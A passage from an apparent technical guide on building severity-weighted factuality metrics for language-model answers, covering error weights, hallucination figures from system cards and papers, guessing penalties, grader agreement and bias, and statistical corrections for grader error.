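The weights matter when these counts disagree. Suppose two invented systems each answer the same 100 questions:

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 60 | 100 |
| Major errors | 10 | 16 |
| Critical errors | 4 | 1 |
| Points with weights 1, 1, 1 | 74 | 117 |
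| Points with weights 1, 5, 10 | 150 | 190 |
| Points with weights 1, 5, 25 | 210 | 205 |
| Points with weights 1, 10, 100 | 560 | 360 |

With minor errors fixed at 1 penalty point and major errors at 5, P has 110 points from those errors and Q has 180. Q has three fewer critical errors, so it ranks ahead of P if each critical error adds more than 70 ÷ 3 ≈ 23.3 points. The usual weight of 25 is barely above that, and one more critical error in Q would put P ahead.

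A builder can publish this break-even weight beside the scores so that readers can choose a system without accepting the builder's own weights. For example, someone who needs answers to medical questions may think a critical error is worse than 23 minor ones and pick Q, while someone who wants help with pub quizzes may not.

### Major and minor errors in OpenAI's reports

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety and behaviour, describes a simple version of severity classes. A model with web access read answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use and marked their factual errors as major or minor. The two "hallucination rates" compared in the first section are based on these labels. The first three columns of numbers below are from OpenAI's chart. The last is an estimate from those three, assuming OpenAI pooled the claims from all answers.

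| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

The two rates are nearly equal for gpt-5-thinking but far apart for o3. An answer contains many claims, so it has many chances to include an error. If wrong claims were spread randomly, about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and 70% of o3's would contain at least one. Counting only major errors lowers these figures, as does any clustering of errors in the same answers.

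gpt-5-thinking's rate of wrong claims was 65% lower than o3's, and its rate of answers with a major error was 78% lower. For every 100 wrong claims, gpt-5-thinking had about 14 answers with a major error and o3 had about 20. So gpt-5-thinking's errors were either less often major or more often clustered in the same answers, but the chart can't show which.

OpenAI's discussion of hallucinations doesn't define a major error, so the second figure is hard to interpret. People agreed with the grader about the truth of 75% of claims, but that check didn't cover how serious the errors were.

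OpenAI kept both measures in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December with GPT-5.2. With web browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking got fewer than 1% of claims wrong in each of five fields, including law and finance. The news site Aigazine reported that, overall, 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its answers had a major error.

Those two numbers imply that the average answer had at least seven claims, since every answer with a major error has at least one wrong claim. An average of exactly seven would require nearly every wrong claim to be a major error and the only one in its answer, so the grader probably found many more claims per answer than it had in August. Between the two cards, GPT-5 Thinking's share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. The model was nominally the same, so OpenAI probably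 changed the prompts, the grader or the settings, and the figures are only comparable within a card.

By September 2026, OpenAI no longer divided errors into major and minor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hallucination test based on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two OpenAI documents from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), have a section with the same title as the Astra card's section on hallucinations. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI doesn't always properly explain the evaluations in the Astra card.

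The first of Astra's measures would treat answers A and B alike, since both contain an error. The second partly reflects harm, because people are more likely to report an error that matters to them. But they can only report errors they notice. A user who believes in the £700 penalty waits six months and never complains, while one who knows when the bank was founded may report the wrong year.

OpenAI has also limited a comparison to high-stakes questions instead of grading each error by its consequences. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. This weights errors by subject, which takes little work, but the answer to a high-stakes question can contain a trivial error. The figure is also relative, so it doesn't give the starting rate.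 A fall from 20% to 9.5% and one from 2% to 0.95% are both reductions of 52.5%.

### Clinical scales

Errors in medicine have clearer consequences than errors in most subjects, and clinicians are used to grading harm. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check notes that a model had written from transcripts of consultations. An error was major if leaving it uncorrected could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The clinicians found invented content in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, and 84 of these errors (44%) were major. They also found 1,712 sentences in the transcripts whose content was wrongly left out of the notes, and 286 of these omissions (17%) were major.

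An invented statement was therefore much more likely to be dangerous than an omission, but omissions were so common that they still accounted for more than three times as many major errors. If a minor error counts for 1 point and a major one for 25, omissions total about 8,600 points and inventions about 2,200. A developer who looked only at the percentages might concentrate on inventions, even though omissions are the larger problem.

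Clinicians' time is expensive, which tempts researchers to replace their judgement with a word list. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, searches medical answers for risky wording, such as instructions to stop a drug, warnings against a treatment, doses or advice to seek emergency care. Doshi set a weight for each phrase by hand. The score is

score = sum of the weights of the phrases found ÷ (1 + log(1 + length in tokens))

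On 200 invented patient questions, 31% of the answers from the largest of three FLAN-T5 models contained an instruction about treatment and 34% contained urgent advice. For the middle-sized model, both figures were below 3%. These models are small and old, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants.

The risk score doesn't depend on whether the advice is right, as Doshi acknowledges. In one test question, someone who has had chest tightness and shortness of breath for several hours asks whether to wait at home. "Go to the emergency room" is good advice but raises the score, while "It's probably nothing" could kill the patient and might not match any phrase on the list. The method is useful for finding answers that a clinician should read, because errors in them would matter, but it can't supply the severity weights.

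For HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for things a response shouldn't do. A model then marks which criteria a response meets. The same error can therefore have different weights in different conversations. A response that fails to mention a hospital might lose 10 points if the user has chest pain and none if the user has a blister.

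### Models with equal accuracy and different severity

If serious errors were a fixed fraction of all errors, a plain error rate would rank models as well as a weighted score. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 10,000 questions in eight fields, answered by 21 models with downloadable weights. Pairs of other models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 in steps of 0.5. A score of 1 means an imprecision that keeps the gist, 2 a moderate error, 3 an error that would mislead a typical reader, and 4 a confident fabrication.

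Wang borrows a formula from the study of earthquakes to summarise each model's errors:

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, and b is how fast N falls as m rises. When b is 1, N falls by a factor of ten with each extra point of severity. A lower b means that a larger share of the errors are severe. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong (many of the questions were traps), but b was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral. Each extra point of severity cuts N by a factor of 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral.

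The 21 models form 210 possible pairs. Wang reports that, using human ratings, 85 of these pairs had error rates within five percentage points of each other but ranges of uncertainty for b that did not overlap. Using scores from model graders, the count was 31. This is the safer figure because the human study that Wang describes in detail covers only 519 answers from 15 of the models.

The value of b is also a poor guide to how many severe errors a model makes. Wang's program fitted b to errors above a different minimum severity for each model. In the table of model-graded results, b is fitted to all 5,548 errors for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only to the 231 with a severity of at least 2.5 for Ministral-14B. Gemma-3-4B has a milder slope than GPT-OSS-20B (b is 1.04 against 0.89), yet it made 371 errors with a severity of 3 or more, while GPT-OSS-20B made at most 171. Their overall error rates were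 56% and 61%, respectively.

When Wang merged the nine severity levels into five, the new ranking by the slope b had a correlation of only 0.16 with the old one. Counting severe errors directly avoids this problem, and the main finding still holds. Among the pairs with similar error rates, 58 had significantly different numbers of errors at severity 3 or above. These counts still depend on the graders' severity ratings, which agreed only moderately.

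Small errors are common and so cheaper to count than severe ones, which are rare, but they gave poor estimates of severe errors when Wang used errors on easy questions to predict severe errors on hard ones. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the true count for only 4 of the 21 models, and they were never too high. Severe errors also tended to be of a different kind. In the human study, 71% of the mildest errors were facts that the model had recalled wrongly, whereas the most common kind among the most severe errors was invention (39%).

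### Weights from expected loss

Instead of choosing a weight from a scale, a builder can estimate what the error costs:

weight = chance that the reader relies on the claim × cost of acting on it

If 60% of users who read answer A would believe the £700 penalty and wait, the weight of that error is 0.6 × £451 = £271. Answer B gives the wrong number of branches, which could matter to a user who has to withdraw in person. If that applies to 2% of users and a wasted trip costs £10, the weight is 20p. The first error is then more than 1,300 times as bad as the second, whereas the translators' scale makes it 25 times as bad. Both probabilities are invented, but their ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of about 50 to bring the result down to 25.

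The cost of an error has to be the difference between what happens and what would have happened with the correct claim. For the £490 penalty overstated by £20, that difference is only £10, although the error is material.

Errors that cause a loss only in combination need more care. In the earlier answer, the three wrong figures reverse the advice only when they occur together. A grader who adds each error on its own to an otherwise correct answer finds no loss and gives all three a weight of zero. A grader who starts from the faulty answer and corrects each error on its own finds that any correction restores the right advice, so each error gets the full £451, for a total of £1,353, although the user loses only £451. It is better to work out the loss for the whole answer and then divide it among the errors that caused it, which here gives about £150 each.

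Penalty points also favour an empty reply, which scores 0 and so ranks best, ahead of answer B with 3. But a user who gets no advice may well wait six months and lose £451, the same as someone who believes answer A. A builder should therefore add penalty points for missing advice too, based on what the reader would probably do without it.

The method works best when the harm is financial. Few people would put a price on a missed allergy, and the probability that a reader relies on a claim is usually a guess. The method can still guide the choice of classes, because a builder who can't say whether an error costs £200 or £400 still knows that it costs far more than £2.

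### Penalties that discourage guessing

Weights change how a model behaves if its developer trains or selects it on the score. In particular, they determine when an unsure model should answer. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and takes away w points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × w

points from answering. This is above zero when p is greater than w ÷ (1 + w). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the test designer sets w ÷ (1 + w) equal to t, which gives

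w = t ÷ (1 − t)

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9, although the paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, which would make answering worthwhile from 67%. Of the ten popular tests the paper examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Such tests have no penalty for wrong answers, so a guess can never lower the score.

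A very small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post on the same research, compares two models on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%.

| Confidence needed | Penalty | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
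|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 50% | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 75% | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 90% | 9 | −212 | −651 |

The newer model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 2 ÷ 49, or about 0.04 points. Under the three larger penalties, both models would have scored higher by declining every question. This comparison is a little unfair, because neither was told about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers and graders can check whether it does.

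The same formula helps in reading results from the knowledge test AA-Omniscience. If a is the share of correct answers and h is the test's hallucination rate (the share of the remaining responses that are wrong), a model's score is

a − w × (1 − a) × h

The test's main index, as Artificial Analysis first published it, subtracts wrong answers from right ones. This sets w at 1, so an answer raises the expected score if it is more likely to be right than wrong. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got 70.8% of the questions right. To score above zero, it would need a hallucination rate below 81% at t = 0.75 and below 27% at t = 0.9. The same calculation applies to the newer models that have replaced it. A model that answers many questions correctly but guesses at most of the rest may be a bad choice for a pharmacy, even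 if it is a good one for a quiz.

The hallucination rate on its own ranks the two invented models from the first section in the wrong order. The model with 90 right answers has the worse rate, but it scores higher at every penalty because it has more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the product and the users. The savings example shows how much a harm-based threshold can differ from a standard one. Suppose a model can't determine whether the user's penalty is £49 or £700, and the user will wait unless told to repay. Advice to repay gains the user £451 if the penalty is £49 and loses them £200 if it is £700, so it is worth giving when the chance of £49 is above 200 ÷ 651, or 31%. A test with t = 0.9 would train the model to withhold the advice unless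 that chance was above 90%.

In this case the model can do better than either by telling the user to repay now if the penalty is below £500, which is correct whatever the penalty is. A scheme with only right, wrong and "I don't know" has no category for this answer, and Kalai and colleagues accept that the three categories are incomplete. Their framework also doesn't distinguish large errors from small ones, and it counts any biography with at least one falsehood as an error.

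Long answers need a confidence threshold for each claim, and severity weights set one even if the builder doesn't intend it. If a metric gives 1 point for every true claim and deducts 25 for a critical error, a model should state the bank's penalty only when it is more than 96% sure (25 ÷ 26). The model's safest way to score well is then to write about the bank's history and leave the penalty out. Giving 25 points for stating the penalty correctly would lower the threshold to 50%. A builder who increases the deduction for an error should consider whether to increase the reward for the same claim too.

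### Adding, averaging and failing

A builder also has to decide how to turn the points into a score for an answer. The table compares three methods on answer A, the version of A padded to 60 claims, answer B, and an invented savings guide with 100 claims and 30 errors, all minor.

| | Answer A | A, padded | Answer B | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total points | 27 | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Points per claim | 1.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
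| Fails for a critical error | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Adding up the error points makes the guide look worse than answer A, mainly because the guide is five times as long. Averaging the points per claim corrects for length, but it also means that padding A cuts its error score by two-thirds. If A had more than 90 claims, it would score better than the guide on this measure but still cost its user £451.

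Averaging per word has the same weakness, and a wordier style also lowers the score without adding any claims. Dividing by length is safe for translations because the original text largely determines how long they should be, but nothing comparable determines the length of a model's answer to a question. Doshi's formula, which divides by the logarithm of the length, is harder to exploit. Going from 400 to 1,200 tokens lowers that score by only 14%.

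OpenAI goes further on HealthBench and adjusts scores directly for length. A response of 2,000 characters keeps its score. A longer one loses 2.99 points for every extra 500 characters, and a shorter one gains points at the same rate.

| Model | Score before adjustment | Average characters | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
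| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

Astra ranks last of these three before the length adjustment and first after it. It overtakes both others once the penalty exceeds about 1.7 points per 500 characters, so OpenAI's conclusion depends on a substantial penalty but not on the exact rate. The adjustment is reasonable because longer responses have more chances to meet a criterion, but like length-controlled scoring, it treats a useful warning the same as padding.

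Failing any answer that has a critical error is the simplest way to keep minor errors or earned points from outweighing it. Under the translators' weights, 26 minor errors count for more than one critical error, and giving critical errors a larger weight only raises the number of minor errors needed. In HealthBench, a response that earns 25 of 30 possible points but loses 10 for a dangerous instruction still scores 50%, the same as a harmless response that covers half of what it should.

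But a rule that no number of small errors can equal a large one goes too far for a whole service. If an error costs each of 100,000 readers £5, they lose £500,000 in total, far more than one reader loses through answer A. Within a single answer, the trouble usually comes from giving points to harmless errors. The 26 minor errors might all be wrong dates that change nobody's decision, so their total expected loss is close to zero. A builder can leave them out of the harm score and list them separately as factual errors.

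The pass-or-fail rule treats an answer with one critical error the same as an answer with five. False alarms also add up over a long answer, as they do over a long chain of reasoning steps. A grader that wrongly calls 1% of harmless claims critical, independently of one another, will fail about 45% of sound answers with 60 claims. Critical errors are also rare, so comparing systems requires many answers. Systems P and Q had critical errors in 4 and 1 of their 100 answers, respectively (if no answer had two), and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 4% and 1%, a builder would need about 420 answers from each system.

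An evaluation can compare systems by their share of answers with a critical error, and use the points from major and minor errors only when those shares are too close to tell the systems apart. Minor errors still deserve attention, partly because readers notice them. A user who spots that answer B has the wrong founding year, number of branches and number of customers may stop believing the rest of it, leave the card unpaid and lose the same £451.

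## Testing the metric and reporting its results

Severity weights and the counts they apply to depend on graders' labels, which are sometimes wrong. A builder should find out how often graders make mistakes before comparing systems, then check that the finished metric responds to the right changes in an answer.

### Writing the labelling guide

Graders can agree about which answers are wrong and still disagree about why. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) collected twelve models' answers to mathematics problems in eleven languages. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for one fault, in which a solution mentions a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers judged 179 of these answers. They agreed with Claude almost perfectly about which answers were correct (kappa 0.93), but hardly better than chance about which wrong answers had the fault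 (kappa 0.09).

Most of the disagreement came from the instructions. The native speakers had worked from a narrower definition, an example and a yes-or-no question. When Beesetty gave Claude the same instructions word for word, its kappa with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64. The two groups of people had a kappa of 0.66 with each other. (These figures leave out cases that a grader found unclear.)

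People and models should therefore work from the same guide. For each fault, it needs a question, an example and a near miss:

| Fault | Question | Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Would the reader lose an answer, a reason or a needed warning without this? | The bank's history | A reminder to keep money for emergencies |
| Logical error | If the premises were true, would this step follow? | "It charges for early withdrawal, so its rates must be low" | "The penalty is £700, so repaying now loses £200" |
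| Materially misleading claim | Could the belief this creates change the reader's decision? | A £700 penalty | The wrong founding year |

Graders also need to be able to give one passage several labels. In Beesetty's study, half of the wrong answers showed signs of more than one fault, but the program recorded only the first one it found. The dropped-detail fault made up between 26% and 76% of failures, depending on the order of the tests. Answer A's aside about savings rates is both false and a logical error, so a program that stopped at "false" would report no logical errors in A.

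The guide should also cover uncertain cases. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, told graders to mark a claim as supported only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it, including names and dates. Graders chose "cannot tell" if the evidence conflicted or covered only part of the claim. They could not use their own knowledge, and they judged relevance as if the claim were true, which kept relevance separate from support.

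Severity also needs written definitions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had models grade how much it would matter if a clinical note left out particular details. The kappa between two models grading without a written scale was 0.18, compared with 0.66 between two models that had one. The two tests used different pairs of models and different details, so the scale may not explain the whole difference.

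### Measuring agreement and settling disputes

A builder should calculate kappa separately for each fault, because an average can hide a fault that graders can't recognise. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), annotators agreed well on how many incorrect facts each system produced, but their agreement on misleading text was close to zero. With agreement that low, a count of misleading claims would mean very little. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for kappa and notes that many textbooks ask for 0.80.

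Percentage agreement can look high when faults are rare, as the first section showed. If two graders each flag 10 of 1,000 claims as misleading but share only 5 flags, they agree on 99% of the claims (kappa 0.49), yet each confirms only half of the other's flags. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a model and human annotators agreed on 88% of decisions about errors in AI agents' work, with a kappa of 0.54. A report of the metric's results should include the share of flags that a second grader confirms.

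Once the graders have worked separately, someone has to settle their disagreements. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), pairs of law students labelled the errors in 480 answers about Vietnamese law, with a kappa of 0.72. The group then resolved every disagreement in a session moderated by the lead researcher. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also lead people to defer to the moderator, so kappa should be calculated from the labels the graders gave before the discussion.

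Majority voting takes less time. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) counted a translation as wrong if at least two of three models found an error, and the error as major if at least two called it major. If each grader were wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But voting can't remove errors that the graders share, and in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two model graders shared about two-thirds of their errors.

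Some disputes come from a faulty question. In Beesetty's sample, Claude found the dropped-detail fault 1.81 times as often as native speakers did. Much of the excess came from two problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations had lost a necessary clause. The models had solved the problems as translated, so their answers didn't match the reference answers. Without those two problems, the ratio was 1.17.

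### How well models grade

OpenAI found that people agreed with its grader on 75% of claims when judging whether they were true. Judging how serious an error is can be harder for a model. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 25 students to rate Chinese descriptions of photographs on a scale from 0 to 100. Each description had one planted error. If the photograph showed a man in a yellow shirt playing tennis, the description might mention a woman, a boy, a purple shirt or a yellow coat. The students sometimes saw the photograph and sometimes a correct description instead.

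In both conditions, the students gave the lowest ratings to errors of gender, followed by colour, age and type of clothing. They rated colour errors 16 points below age errors on average. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models rated colour errors slightly higher than age errors, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only Doubao, a ByteDance model, ranked all four kinds in the same order as the students, and it did so only when working from text and distinguished them less clearly than the students did. Sun and colleagues recommend DeepSeek-V3 as a grader because its scores correlated best with people's, but it came first on only two of the four correlations they calculated.

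The main test used only eight photographs, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The students and models also rated general quality without knowing what the description was for. If the police were looking for the tennis player, a mistake about age might matter more than one about the shirt. A builder should therefore tell the grader what decision the reader has to make and how each severity class is defined, rather than just asking how bad an error is.

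On some tasks, models match experts' scores more closely than other people do. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of models' scores for clinical reasoning had a correlation of 0.66 with the expert panels' scores. The correlation was 0.31 for a second group of people, though they rescored only 30 cases.

Model graders also tend to favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5's figure of 0.97 could not have been much higher, because the other models ranked its answers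 about second on average.

Naming the authors made little difference to this preference, which suggests the models were responding to style or to shared ideas about what makes a good answer. Answers twice as long also ranked 1.31 places higher, so recent graders may still have a length bias, though the longer answers may have been more complete. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody can yet say which rankings were closest to expert opinion.

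Yes-or-no criteria don't remove self-preference either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found it even for criteria that a program could check. On the medical test HealthBench, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among models from different companies reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

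Some of the earlier evidence that models favour their own answers was weaker than it seemed. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging other answers to it. When they replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements, which have no writing style to recognise. The preference disappeared when the models didn't know who had chosen each set. But models favoured sets labelled as their own, even when the labels were false. The safest course is to hide the names and use a grader from a company whose models aren't in the comparison.

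A model's harshness can also change from one test to another. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), changing the scoring scheme for the same essays shifted some models' harshness by nearly 0.8 standard deviations. A builder can detect such shifts by keeping a small set of human-labeled answers and regrading them whenever the model, the instructions or the subject changes.

### Correcting a rate for grader error

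Suppose a grader flags 8% of a system's answers as materially misleading. Some flags are false alarms, and some misleading answers have no flag. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of misleading answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of sound answers that it passes. The flagged rate is then

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

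true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders. With 8% flagged, it gives:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 6.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 8.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.0% |
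| 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0% |

When errors are rare, specificity matters more than sensitivity, because nearly all the answers are sound and any of them could be wrongly flagged. A difference of four percentage points in specificity can mean the difference between an estimated error rate of 6.5% and one of 1.4%.

Few builders know the specificity that precisely. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. Measured against labels for 164 pairs, it had a sensitivity of 0.87 (61/70) and a specificity of 0.97 (91/94). The specificity is based on only 94 pairs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.99. In the example with 8% flagged and a sensitivity of 0.80, that range allows a true rate anywhere from zero to nearly 9%.

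The report should therefore give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If f is the flagged rate among n answers, r the corrected rate, s the sensitivity measured on m₁ misleading answers, and c the specificity measured on m₀ sound ones, the standard error is approximately

√[f(1 − f) ÷ n + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c) ÷ m₀ + r² × s(1 − s) ÷ m₁] ÷ (s + c − 1)

With 1,000 graded answers, 250 labelled sound answers and 50 labelled misleading ones, the estimate of 6.5% has a 95% interval of about 3% to 10%. The labelled set deliberately includes more sound answers than misleading ones because the specificity contributes most of the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that improve the interval for small samples.

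If people labelled 300 randomly chosen answers and the builder ignored the model, the interval would be narrower, about 4% to 9%. Lee and colleagues got a similar result for all seven model graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. On an easier test, a model grader had the advantage. Using a model and correcting its results is therefore worthwhile if the grader is very accurate, or if the builder can reuse the human labels for many systems.

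Reusing labels has its own risk, because a grader may judge one system's answers more accurately than another's. Suppose two systems both mislead in 5% of answers, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.80 for both, but its specificity is 0.97 for the first and 0.93 for the second. It will flag 6.9% of the first system's answers and 10.7% of the second's. If the builder measured specificity only on the first system and used it to correct both rates, the results would be 5.0% and 9.9%, and the second system would appear to mislead about twice as often as the first.

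*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports differences like this in real data. The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. For one grader on biology questions, it was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using one model's labels to correct both could even produce a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each model, with an interval, before comparing them.

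Another method adjusts the flagged rate by the difference between human and model labels on a random sample:

true rate = flagged rate + (human rate in the sample − flagged rate in the sample)

If the grader flags 8% of all answers, and in the sample it flags 9% while people flag 6%, the estimate is 8% + (6% − 9%) = 5%. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of this method was more stable than the first correction. But it needs a sample from each system, and Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the true error rate in the sample differs from the rate in the full set.

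If the grader flags nothing and nobody has measured its sensitivity, no formula helps, because there may be no errors or the grader may be unable to detect them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that reported no problems in a batch of customer conversations, although it recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of problem in the human-checked data.

### How many answers to grade

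A system may still make major errors even if a test of 300 answers finds none. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, when n independent answers contain no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit for the error rate is 3 ÷ n. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 answers with no errors. If the grader also misses a fifth of major errors and flags none in 300 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1.25%.

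Counting claims instead of answers seems to provide a larger sample, but claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. A model that misreads the terms of a savings account may get the penalty, the net gain and the advice wrong. The number of independent claims that would carry the same information is roughly

claims ÷ (1 + (claims per answer − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between claims in one answer. For 100 answers of 20 claims each and a correlation of 0.1, this gives 2,000 ÷ 2.9, or about 690. If 90% of the claims are correct, the margin of error is 2.2 percentage points, not the 1.3 that 2,000 independent claims would give.

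A *bootstrap* accounts for this without an estimate of ρ. A program draws 100 answers at random from the 100, allowing repeats, recalculates the precision from all their claims, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. The study of scientific reviewers resampled whole papers in the same way. When two systems answer the same questions, the program should draw questions and keep both systems' answers to each one together. The bootstrap doesn't work when there are no errors, because every draw then has zero errors too, so the 3 ÷ n rule is better then.

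### Four tests of the metric

Accurate labels can still produce a bad score if the metric combines them badly. To test for this, the builder makes four changes to an answer, one at a time, and checks which figures change. The table uses answer B as the starting point.

| Change to answer B | Should move | Should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Add ten true but useless claims | Padding, from 5 of 20 claims to 15 of 30 | All error counts; precision without padding (80%) |
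| Join two unrelated true statements with "so" | Logical errors outside the main argument, from 0 to 1 | Factual precision; misleading claims; padding |
| Change the penalty to £700 and the advice to "wait" | Misleading claims, from 0 to 1; vital precision, from 4/4 to 3/4; severity points, from 3 to 28 | Logical errors; padding |
| Delete the penalty and adjust the total | Vital recall, from 4/4 to 3/4 | Vital precision; misleading claims; logical errors |

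The first change raises ordinary factual precision from 85% to 90%, so a metric that relies on that figure fails the test. The second adds an *idle* logical error, one that nothing else depends on. In the third, the tester has to change the advice as well as the number. Advice to repay would not follow from a £700 penalty, so changing only the number would add a logical error too.

The fourth change doesn't make answer B materially misleading, since repaying the card is still the right choice. To test an omission that does mislead, the builder can delete the £600 of card interest and the advice to repay, leaving only the costs of withdrawing. The count of misleading claims should then rise from 0 to 1.

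Test edits need to change an answer's scores by more than those scores vary when the unedited answer is scored repeatedly. Falsifying the key fact in VITALERRORS lowered FActScore by only 6 points. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, and it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. A builder should therefore score each unedited answer several times and run the tests on many answers.

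Model graders are most likely to miss omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differ by one error and had eight versions of a model grader score both notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the graders' ability to give the flawed note the lower score was 0.79 to 0.94 for additions or alterations, but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions and having graders vote did not solve the problem.

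Having the model list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped it find omissions. A single-prompt version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. A version that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively. Both still missed most omissions, so people should check for missing facts in at least a sample of answers.

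Deleting a fact from an answer is hard because the answer can repeat it. Of Fox and colleagues' 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 71 passed a later check. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. If answer B mentions the £49 twice and the tester deletes only one mention, a metric that detects no omission is correct.

### Training on a factuality score

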